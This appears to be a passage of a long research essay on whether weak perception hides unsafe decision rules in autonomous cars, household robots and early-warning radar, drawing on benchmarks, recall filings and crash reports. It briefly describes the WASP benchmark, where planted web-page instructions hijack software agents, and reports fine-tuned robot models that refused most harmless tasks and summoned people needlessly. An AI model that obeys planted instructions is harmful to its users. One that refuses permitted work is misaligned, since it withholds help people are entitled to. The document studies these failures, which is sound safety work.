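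A version of the planner with a few basic safeguards scored zero in 29 of 1,198 scenes, and in 23 of those its planned path ran off the road. Besides a path, the network outputs a map of where it predicts road. One safeguard moved the path back whenever it left this predicted road, but it acted in only 27 of the 113 cases where the path left the actual road, because the map usually showed road where there was none. This is a perception failure, and a planner that detected the edge correctly would presumably have stayed on the road more often.

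Shu and colleagues nevertheless left the image processing unchanged and retrained only the part of the network that draws the path, with a penalty for coming within 15 centimetres of the true road edge. In the scenes where an early version of this new part drew at least half of the paths, exits from the road fell from 101 to 42, and the typical sideways shift was only 11 centimetres. A slightly larger margin may make up for a missing edge, or the image-processing layers may have registered the edge all along, in a form that the path-drawing part could learn to use but that did not appear on the map. The results fit both explanations, and this ambiguity is the difficulty with networks that have no clean boundary between seeing and deciding.

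The extra margin could also do harm. When an earlier version drew every path, at-fault collisions in the same 1,198 scenes rose from 5 to 9. Moving away from the road edge can bring the car closer to a vehicle beside it, so the final system switches to the original path when another vehicle is close.

The planner also set off too early. With no vehicle visible ahead, it pulled away before the human driver had done so in 180 of 201 starts from rest. It never did this with a vehicle within 10 metres, and it overlooked such a vehicle in only 8 of 261 starts. The car waited because it detected the vehicle ahead. With worse cameras, it would have missed more of these vehicles and might have driven into them, whereas the drone that cannot recognise a target is unable to attack.

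Shu and colleagues trace part of the planner's early starts, which look like bad decisions, to its input. The planner receives two images from the front camera, taken a second apart, and these contain little evidence of when to leave. A fuller description of the scene might not have shown this either. In about half of 1,426 recorded moments when a human driver was standing still with no red light on the route and no vehicle within 15 metres, the driver stayed put for at least another 5.5 seconds. "Too early" also means only earlier than the human driver. On an empty street this may endanger nobody, although the competition penalises it when the car gets too far from the recorded path.

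The team responded with a written rule that holds a stationary car until the vehicle ahead has moved off. Under this fallback, the vehicle behind ran into the waiting car in 76 scenes. The number fell to 39 when the researchers let the car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres if a separate detector had found the road clear. Both numbers are probably too high, because the simulator replays the vehicle behind from a recording, so that vehicle cannot brake as a real driver would.

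### Household robots that recognise the danger

A household robot may recognise that metal in a microwave is dangerous and still switch the microwave on with a spoon inside. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested for this failure in nine language models of the kind some robots use to plan their actions. They replaced perception with a written description of the kitchen that listed every object and its relevant properties, such as whether a plate was metal, dirty or hot.

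In the first part of the test, each model judged 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe. In the second, it wrote complete plans for 243 tasks, such as boiling a potato. The average scene contained 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, and every task had at least one safe plan. A simulator carried out each plan in text and recorded whether it achieved the goal and whether it caused a hazard along the way or left one behind, such as a burner still on.

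The table gives the results for four of the models in per cent. The only examples in the plain prompt were ordinary successful plans. The full prompt also included safety guidelines and examples of plans that avoided hazards, and the model reviewed its plan before submitting it.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Plans without hazards, plain prompt | Plans without hazards, full prompt | Successful plans without hazards, full prompt |
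|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4 | 31.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 | 30.6 |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to stay safe over a long plan. Some of this gap arises because small error rates compound. A model that catches 96.4% of hazards would get past 12 of them without a mistake only 64% of the time, if its misses are independent. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 managed 72% with the full prompt. The same calculation gives 91% for Gemini-3-pro and 73% for GPT-5-mini, not far above their actual results. With the full prompt, then, these models were about as safe as expected from their ability to recognise single hazards.

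With the plain prompt, Gemini-3-pro produced a hazard-free plan only 37.5% of the time, although it had the same complete description of the kitchen and could recognise almost every unsafe action when asked. The question about single actions had included a safety reminder, and the plain planning prompt had not. The model often did not apply what it knew about hazards when the prompt didn't mention safety. Better sensors would not have helped, since the description was already perfect.

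In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot's model more help with perception. Their simulated robot carried out household tasks from camera images, and hazards arose along the way. With its ordinary input, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 18.4% of the tasks with every hazard dealt with. This rose to 20.0% when the researchers made it describe the objects and their positions before it planned, and to 28.0% when they added a structured graph of the scene, which recorded, for instance, that a tap was running or that a cloth lay next to a stove.

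The gain came mostly from hazards that the robot could deal with after a risky step, such as a tap left running. Its success rate on these rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. It did much worse on hazards that it had to remove beforehand, such as dust on a plate that was about to hold food. Its success rate on those was 17.2% with either ordinary input or the written description, and 19.2% with the graph.

Sima and colleagues argue that the model could not predict how its next action would make a harmless situation dangerous, even when it perceived the situation accurately. The evidence for accurate perception is weak because this experiment, unlike *CAPSafe*, never gave the robot the true scene. Making a model describe the same images in words adds no new information, and the graph was built by a second, larger model that could also make mistakes.

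The full system combined the graph with rules about what is dangerous and instructions for dealing with each danger, and its safe completion rate was 48.7%. Without the instructions, the rate was only 28.1%. Perception mattered more once the robot had instructions. When the researchers made the full system rebuild its graph from the current view at every step, so that it lost track of a running tap as soon as the tap was out of sight, the rate dropped to 40.0%.

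*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and marks each answer in stages. A model sees one picture or a short sequence of pictures, and an instruction to a robot. It must first choose a type of response, such as carrying on, refusing, asking a question or calling a person, then identify the risk, and finally propose a next step that would deal with it. An answer counts as complete only if it passes every stage that applies. The best model, Claude-Opus-5.5, gave complete answers for 56.1% of the single pictures and 61.5% of the sequences.

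The most useful results concern sequences in which the task was acceptable but needed a safeguard, such as handing someone a knife with the blade pointing at them. Out of every 100 of these, GPT-6-astra chose the wrong type of response in about 30. In another 4 it chose the right type but misidentified the risk, and in another 18 it got both right but proposed an inadequate next step. The corresponding numbers for Claude-Opus-5.5 were about 31, 5 and 13. At first glance, these models usually understand the danger but often fail to handle it.

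The order of marking makes the models' perception look better than it is, though. A model that overlooks the blade will probably tell the robot to carry on. The benchmark records this as the wrong type of response, so the answer never reaches the stage that covers the risk. Some of the 30 or so early failures may therefore be perception failures. Cui and colleagues also found that visual input mattered a good deal. When they removed the earlier pictures from each sequence, the share of complete answers from GPT-5.6-sol fell from 57.4% to 43.1%.

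Two small models were also trained on 40,000 examples of safe responses. The larger, with 4 billion parameters, raised its share of complete answers on sequences from 13.1% to 27.4% and stopped approving harmful requests. But it also restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks, up from 47.4%, and called for a person in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1%, so part of its new safety came from using the fallback more often.

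### Naming an obstacle and getting past it

*VLAN* allows a more direct comparison because it scores naming and movement separately. A drone and a four-legged robot must each reach a goal without colliding with anything. The first four columns below show the percentage of all attempts that had each combination of naming and movement results. The last two, calculated from the first four, show how often the movement succeeded when the model had named the obstacle correctly and when it had not.

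| Model | Named, succeeded | Named, failed | Misnamed, succeeded | Misnamed, failed | Success if named | Success if misnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 16.4 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 64 | 61 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 68 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 12.8 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 57 | 57 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 59 | 54 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8 | 9.7 | 24.1 | 61.4 | 33 | 28 |
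| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 58.7 | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 23.3 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 17 | 12 |

Naming the obstacle correctly made little difference to success. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 64% of the time when its name was right and 61% when it was wrong, and Llama-3.2-11B did slightly better when it was wrong. A robot can steer around a barrier that it mistakes for a fence. According to the paper, however, the four groups describe outcomes and do not isolate causes.

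The two Qwen2.5 models come closest to the pattern in the claim. The smaller one hardly ever reached the goal, which is largely why it collided in only 5.3% of drone runs and 1.7% of robot runs. The larger one succeeded far more often, in 57% of drone runs instead of 13%, but it collided in 26.8% of drone runs and 25.9% of robot runs. It was mainly better at moving towards a goal. Better perception does not seem to explain the change, since the larger model named the obstacle correctly in 30% of attempts and the smaller one in 28%.

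Software agents that read screens and operate websites can be safe for a similar reason. WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, plants an attacker's instructions in web pages and distinguishes agents that begin to follow them from agents that complete the attacker's task. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives an attack success rate in WASP of 16% to 86% for mainstream agents, but that range does not separate beginning from finishing. An agent that begins the task and fails is harmless only because it lacks skill, and a more capable model could complete the task even if it were no more likely to start. The agent's limit is in action rather than perception, since it has already read the instruction and started to follow it.

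### Averages, invented scenes and clean input

An average can hide the cases that would support the claim. If a robot's safe completions rise from 18% to 20%, it may have become safer in 2% of its tasks, or safer in 10% and more dangerous in 8%. Shu and colleagues compared their finished system with the original planner scene by scene. The average score over 3,625 scenes went up, but while the score rose in 411 scenes, it fell in 176. Because they had changed the planner, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of perception. Running an unchanged planner twice on each scene, once with its ordinary perception and once with the true scene, would identify every scene that had been safe only because the system missed something. None of the driving and robot experiments above reports how many such scenes there were.

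Most of the scenes are also invented. Cui and colleagues used a video generator because filming real accidents would have been unsafe, and the kitchens in *CAPSafe* exist only as text. Researchers chose how many hazards to put in each scene, so the failure rates don't measure how often a robot in a real home would cause harm. *VLAN* included a check on 30 real routes, where the models ranked in a broadly similar order, but 30 routes provide little evidence about rare accidents. The simulator may also partly explain PlanT 2.0's roadworks failures, since a planner trained on more varied obstacles might never have learned to react to cones alone.

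Another weakness of the perfect-perception test is that developers tune a planner to the detector it will work with, not to the true scene. If the detector flickers, they may make the planner wait until an object has appeared in several successive images before it brakes. True input never flickers, so a failure in the test might come from this mismatch rather than from an unsafe rule that would matter on the road.

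In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues show how narrow such adjustments can be, though they did not look for failures on clean input. They tuned a simulated driving system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any of their test scenarios. They then ran a search for errors that would score well on standard measures of perception and still cause a crash, and found them in all five scenarios, for two different planners. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a crash.

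Most of these crash-causing inputs scored higher for perception quality than 99% of the real detector's output, so a high perception score does not guarantee that the planner will avoid a crash. Small random changes to the errors made many of the failures disappear, which suggests they may be very rare in traffic, though Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate how rare. A tester therefore has reason to run the planner both on the true scene and with realistic errors added, because passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

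## Recalls and accident reports from cars and robots in service

Recall filings describe scenes that nobody designed, so they avoid one weakness of the simulator studies. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must send NHTSA a description of the defect and a dated account of how it was found. The company writes the filing, usually in a few pages, and rarely explains how its software works. A filing can therefore show that a rule existed and when it began to cause problems, but it seldom shows exactly what the car perceived.

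### School buses and the rule against blocking them

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still active. The recall that followed is the closest documented match to the claim.

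In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behaviour to existing software features that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo says this behaviour "only manifested" with the August release.

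Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall. The company filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

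The remedy corrected the rule so that staying still for a school bus with active signals now takes precedence over getting out of another vehicle's way. Restoring the old prediction method might also have stopped the violations, but it would have left the faulty rule in the software, where a later change could cause violations again.

This recall passes the first part of the three-part test, because the unsafe rule was there before the change, but it does not pass the other two as they stand. Waymo changed prediction software and fitted no new sensor, and the filing contains no statement that the new predictions were more accurate. In these encounters the predictions look wrong, since a car that waits while children board is not holding the bus up. If they were wrong, a worse input triggered the rule, which is the reverse of the claim. But the new method could have been better on average.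 A bus driver who has almost finished loading intends to move off, and software that detected this intention a few seconds earlier would be more accurate and would also trigger the rule sooner.

Under the definitions used so far, the case gets the lowest grade, decision fault only. It fits loosely, because that grade is meant for faults that no upgrade exposed, and a software update exposed this one. If prediction counted as part of perception, the recall would be a partial case. The old rule and the change that triggered it are both documented, but we would still be inferring that a weakness in the old predictions had kept the rule from being triggered.

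Waymo could settle this by replaying its recorded bus encounters in simulation with each combination of old or new predictions and old or corrected rule. If, under the old rule, the car stayed stopped with the old predictions but drove on with the new ones, the old rule must have had a fault that the old predictions kept from taking effect. Comparing both sets of predictions with what the buses did would then show whether the upgrade had made the predictions more accurate or only changed them.

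NHTSA asked for some of the material needed for such a comparison. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, requested every relevant software change since March 2020 and the versions before and after it, and asked whether each changed component could be swapped with an earlier one. It also requested recordings of the incidents alongside the car's planned path and the paths the car predicted for others. NHTSA wanted three years of complaints and citations, enough to show whether the cars had been passing buses before the August release.

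The letter also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that figure, the absence of collisions is hard to interpret. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It must have driven somewhat under 20 million miles between the wide release in mid-September and the end of the repair, but presumably very few of them were near a school bus.

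### School buses after the repair

The incident that led the regulator to step in may have had a different cause. On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its left side past the stop arm. Waymo told reporters that the lights and stop arm had not been visible from the car's position. If so, the car failed at least partly because it could not see the signals.

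Violations also continued after Waymo corrected the rule. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school mornings and afternoons. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo had already turned down a request from Texas to suspend service around schools, because it considered its software fixes sufficient.

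The NTSB is investigating the best-documented later case, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives its preliminary account. An empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the people who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody crashed.

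The old priority rule plays no part in this account. The car acted correctly at first, then fell back on a human's judgment, which was wrong. Better perception would probably have prevented the violation, because a car that could identify the signals confidently would have had less need for human help. The decision rule was also weak, since one wrong answer from a person in Michigan was enough to set a stationary car moving.

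On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether an earlier remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The article also reports 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) dates the Austin cases to the 2025 school year.

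Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car is cited only if a police officer or a bus camera catches it. The total number of incidents is confidential, and Bot Mutiny points out that opening a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

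These later incidents make it unclear how much of the school-bus problem the priority rule caused. If the remedy removed the conflict between the two rules, as Waymo describes, the priority rule cannot explain violations after 17 November. It would then be only one cause of the problem, accounting for less than half of the incidents by NHTSA's count. If the remedy did not work fully, the rule may have caused more of them. NHTSA's query is meant to find out what caused the later incidents.

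### Tempe, second by second

The log from the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 is far more detailed than anything public about the school buses. The NTSB timeline below shows how the car's classification of the woman and her bicycle kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Kept its speed of 44 mph |
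| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
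| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The "stationary" entries appeared because the software discarded her earlier positions. The predictions at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds came from a second rule. At those moments, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use her movement, but the software treated any vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane as following that lane. It therefore predicted that she would continue up the road when she was walking across it. While the label was wrong, even a perfect memory of her movements might not have been enough to predict her path.

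The recorded speeds suggest that the one-second delay, the best-known feature of the crash, mattered less than the earlier errors. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Its software limited how hard it could brake and kept braking from building up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If the car had started to brake at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, instead of 39 mph.

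The limits themselves made more difference. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in just under 21 metres. Under full braking, allowing a fifth of a second for the brakes to take hold, it would have hit her at roughly 14 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, so no other system intervened.

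After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it could no longer avoid a collision. It also made the Volvo systems available while its own software was driving.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

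Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. It explained that the software had detected the collision but mistaken it for a side impact, so the car tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The software also did not recognise that a person was trapped.

Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but here it harmed the woman by dragging her under the car. The car could start moving because it had not detected her, so its poor perception could not have protected her. This case belongs in the lowest grade at most, and better perception of what lay under the car would very likely have prevented the dragging.

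### Floods, cones and hand signals

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026 over how its cars responded to water, roadworks and police officers. These recalls help to distinguish failures of recognition from wrong priorities, although the distinction is only partly clear from the filings alone.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Incidents described | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (26E026) | May | 3,791 | 1 | Slowed for detected water but did not stop |
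| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | July | 3,871 | 13 | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | November | 4,488 | 11 | Poor recognition and failure to avoid the lane |
| Manual traffic control | November | 4,488 | 1 collision | Did not stay stopped once an officer was hidden from view |

The flood recall is the clearest decision fault of the four. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit reached a stretch flooded too deeply to drive through. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that was potentially too deep and continued at reduced speed. The word "potentially" suggests that the software had not determined the water's depth. Its rule in that case was to slow down, but the safe rule would have been to stop. The recall gets the lowest grade because the affected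 software versions go back to March 2022 and Waymo names no change to perception that could have exposed the rule.

On the day of the incident, Waymo first responded by deliberately barring its cars from places and weather conditions where faster roads were more likely to flood. It imposed this limit while it worked on a permanent remedy.

The freeway filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, Arizona, six cars drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so these were perception failures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo states that these cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the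 freeway, or both.

The second cause could in principle produce the effect at issue. If a car prioritises avoiding hazards in its own lane over staying out of a coned-off lane, it will drive through the cones more often when its sensors detect more hazards. Waymo does not say whether this happened or what the other hazards were. Nobody outside the company knows which of the seven cars had recognised the cones, so outsiders cannot grade the Bay Area incidents higher than "decision fault only", and some may not qualify even for that grade.

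Waymo fixed the two causes separately, by improving how the cars recognise construction zones and ranking those zones above other hazards. It also added a fallback that slows a car when it detects that it may be in such a zone.

The problem returned within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. It also quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again doesn't separate failures to recognize a closed lane from failures to avoid one. Judging whether the summer's remedy helped would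 require comparing the number of incidents with the miles the cars drove on freeways in each period.

A day after the last three incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying that they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country while it worked on a fix.

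In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan explains that in such a roadblock a patrol car weaves across all lanes with its lights on. Other drivers work out that they should stay behind, even if they have never seen it done. Hogan says the robotaxis struggle with this because driving is partly social and their software has trouble interpreting new situations. A sharper camera would probably not have helped much if the car had already detected the patrol car but lacked a suitable rule for it. No public account establishes what this car detected.

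The fourth recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The decision layer seems to have dropped the instruction when the officer was hidden, much as the household robot in Sima and colleagues' experiment lost track of a running tap. A human driver would normally wait. Losing sight of the officer triggered the fault, so perception failed when the rule depended on it. Waymo completed the correction on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

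### Robots in factories, warehouses and on pavements

Accident records for other robots are a poor source for this question. When a robot kills or badly injures a worker in the United States, the employer has to notify the workplace safety regulator, but the notice does not have to list software versions or what the sensors detected before and after an upgrade. Pavement delivery robots generally fall outside the recall system for motor vehicles, so their makers do not publish chronologies like Waymo's.

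The most useful national count is by Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, who found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and in most a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Many industrial robots of that period had little or no ability to detect people, so fences were used as a deliberate limit to keep people away. A worker who went inside the fence to repair a robot lost that protection, and better sensing would have helped. The data behind the count do not record whether a robot's sensors had been changed shortly before a death, so they cannot show whether any of the 41 deaths happened because improved perception removed an accidental safety limit.

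A death in South Korea in November 2023 comes closer to the conditions in which poor perception can protect people. At a vegetable packing plant, a robot arm that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets grabbed a man and crushed him against the conveyor belt. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot's sensor before a test run. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box.

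The robot might not have reached for the man if it had detected nothing where he stood, but it detected something and mislabeled it. A somewhat better sensor might make this kind of accident more likely if it registered more objects without classifying them any better, while one that reliably distinguished people from boxes would prevent it. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that an upgrade caused the accident, so it supports at most the lowest grade. It was chiefly a perception failure, because the robot mislabeled what it detected.

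None of the car or robot incidents described so far is a full case. For cars, this is modest evidence against the claim, because recall filings are public and at least one, on the school buses, did describe an update that activated an old rule. For robots, the records are too sparse for the absence of a case to mean much.

### What happens to the crash rate

Published figures strongly suggest that cars with many sensors have a good crash record, though Waymo produced most of these figures itself. If better perception regularly exposed dangerous rules, the record should be bad. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as having twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, a reduction of about 92%. Rivers notes that by autumn 2026 Waymo was putting its cars' involvement in serious crashes 95% below that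 of human drivers. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also describes an improving record, with caveats.

One of the earlier comparisons, a 2024 joint study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, examined liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would be expected to cause about 26 over the same distance. Even with so few claims, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the usual 95% range for a count of two extends only to about seven. Claims have an advantage over a company's own crash reports because the injured person makes them.

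These figures compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, whereas a direct test of the claim would compare the same car with better and worse sensors. Waymo's cars also never drink or text, and they operate only in mapped areas under limits the company sets, so not all of the difference comes from perception. Still, the figures limit how much harm dormant faults could be causing. If serious crashes are down by 95%, the cars as operated are far safer than human drivers even if dormant faults caused every remaining crash.

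Within that remainder, they could still matter a good deal, just as bad decisions made up most of the remaining risk in Popov and colleagues' model when the car overlooked almost nothing. Crash rates would also leave out many of the incidents described above. The 12 cited cars that passed school buses hit nobody, and neither did the cars in the 11 closed-lane incidents of the autumn. Such behaviour adds to the crash rate only when it leads to a collision, for example with a child or a construction worker.

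Failure to see is still common in accidents that injure people. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) reports that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and that, according to Waymo, the injuries were minor. Waymo also said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, which would have removed roughly seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy.

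No sensor mounted on the car could have seen through the SUV. The decision layer set the car's speed before the child appeared, and NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A rule that kept cars slower on such a street would have reduced the force of the impact further or prevented it. But the accident does not support the idea that poor perception protects people, because a car that detected the child later would have hit the child harder.

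## Air defence and missile warning: what happened when radars and missions grew

Air defence comes closer than driving to meeting the two conditions under which poor perception can protect people. A battery normally launches a missile only after it has detected something and classified it as a threat, so an aircraft it never detects is safe from it. Holding fire is dangerous during a real attack, but on most days there is no attack. Radars and their missions have grown much larger since the 1950s, so if better sensing often triggers old rules, the record of air defence should contain some examples.

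### A warning radar detects the moon

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US Air Force drew up requirements for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the system had to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects. The first site, near Thule in north-west Greenland, began limited operation on 1 October 1960. Each of its four antennas was 165 feet (50 metres) high and 400 feet (122 metres) wide, and the estimated range was 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,630 km).

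Each antenna swept two flat, fan-shaped radar beams across the sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile rising from the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and computers would use its position and speed to predict roughly where it would land. The moon also crossed both beams as it rose on 5 October.

The moon is about 384,000 km away, some 83 times the radar's estimated range. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so it is almost 50 million times weaker from that far away. A missile at that distance would be undetectable, but the moon's disc has roughly ten trillion times the area of a one-square-metre object, which more than makes up for the loss. A much weaker radar would not have detected the moon.

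The delay should still have revealed the distance. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, so a radar can calculate the distance *d* from the time *t* that an echo takes to return:

d = c·t/2

A radar echo from 4,630 km away returns after 31 milliseconds, and one from the moon after about 2.6 seconds. But a radar sends out one pulse after another, and a simple receiver measures each echo's delay from the latest pulse. If the pulses were 31 milliseconds apart, an interval assumed here for illustration, the radar would send more than 80 others before the moon's echo of one pulse arrived. The calculated distance would always be less than 4,630 km. This kind of confusion would explain how an echo from the moon could be mistaken for one from a missile.

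The moon set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado. Ray reports that no predictions of impact followed, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, and add that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, also treated it as false. The timing was another reason for doubt, because the moon took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one, while planners expected a missile's entire flight to last 33 to 46 minutes.

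Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, reports in the memoir *BMEWS* that there were thousands of warnings and that the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex stayed locked for hours. However, NORAD's operations centre was not in the mountain in 1960. Ray places it at Ent Air Force Base.

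Accounts also differ on the size of the supposed attack. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a Time report written more than a year later, describes a single missile, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens. The Time report is mainly about a later false alarm that did send bombers to their runways, so Time may have mixed up the two events. Wright (2015) says in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the system gave a certainty of 99.9%, but acknowledges that some accounts describe calm and others panic. Neither official history mentions that percentage or a number of missiles in its account of the alarm.

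Engineers then kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. McManus describes the Moon Gater, a device that operators turned on when they expected the moon to rise in the radar's view. It changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. A missile's echo returned within a few hundredths of a second, normally before the frequency changed, whereas the moon's echo returned after the change. The device left the receivers slightly out of tune, so the engineers gave up a little sensitivity to deliberately limit what the radar could detect.

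More false alarms followed. Vehicles near the antennas and some test equipment caused electrical interference, but it appeared in only one fan and staff did not act on it. Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they crossed both fans, as a missile would. In July 1961 engineers installed another modification to exclude them. Thule also did not yet have a second type of radar, designed to follow individual objects and reduce false alarms. Budget cuts had delayed it, and construction began only in the month of the moon alarm.

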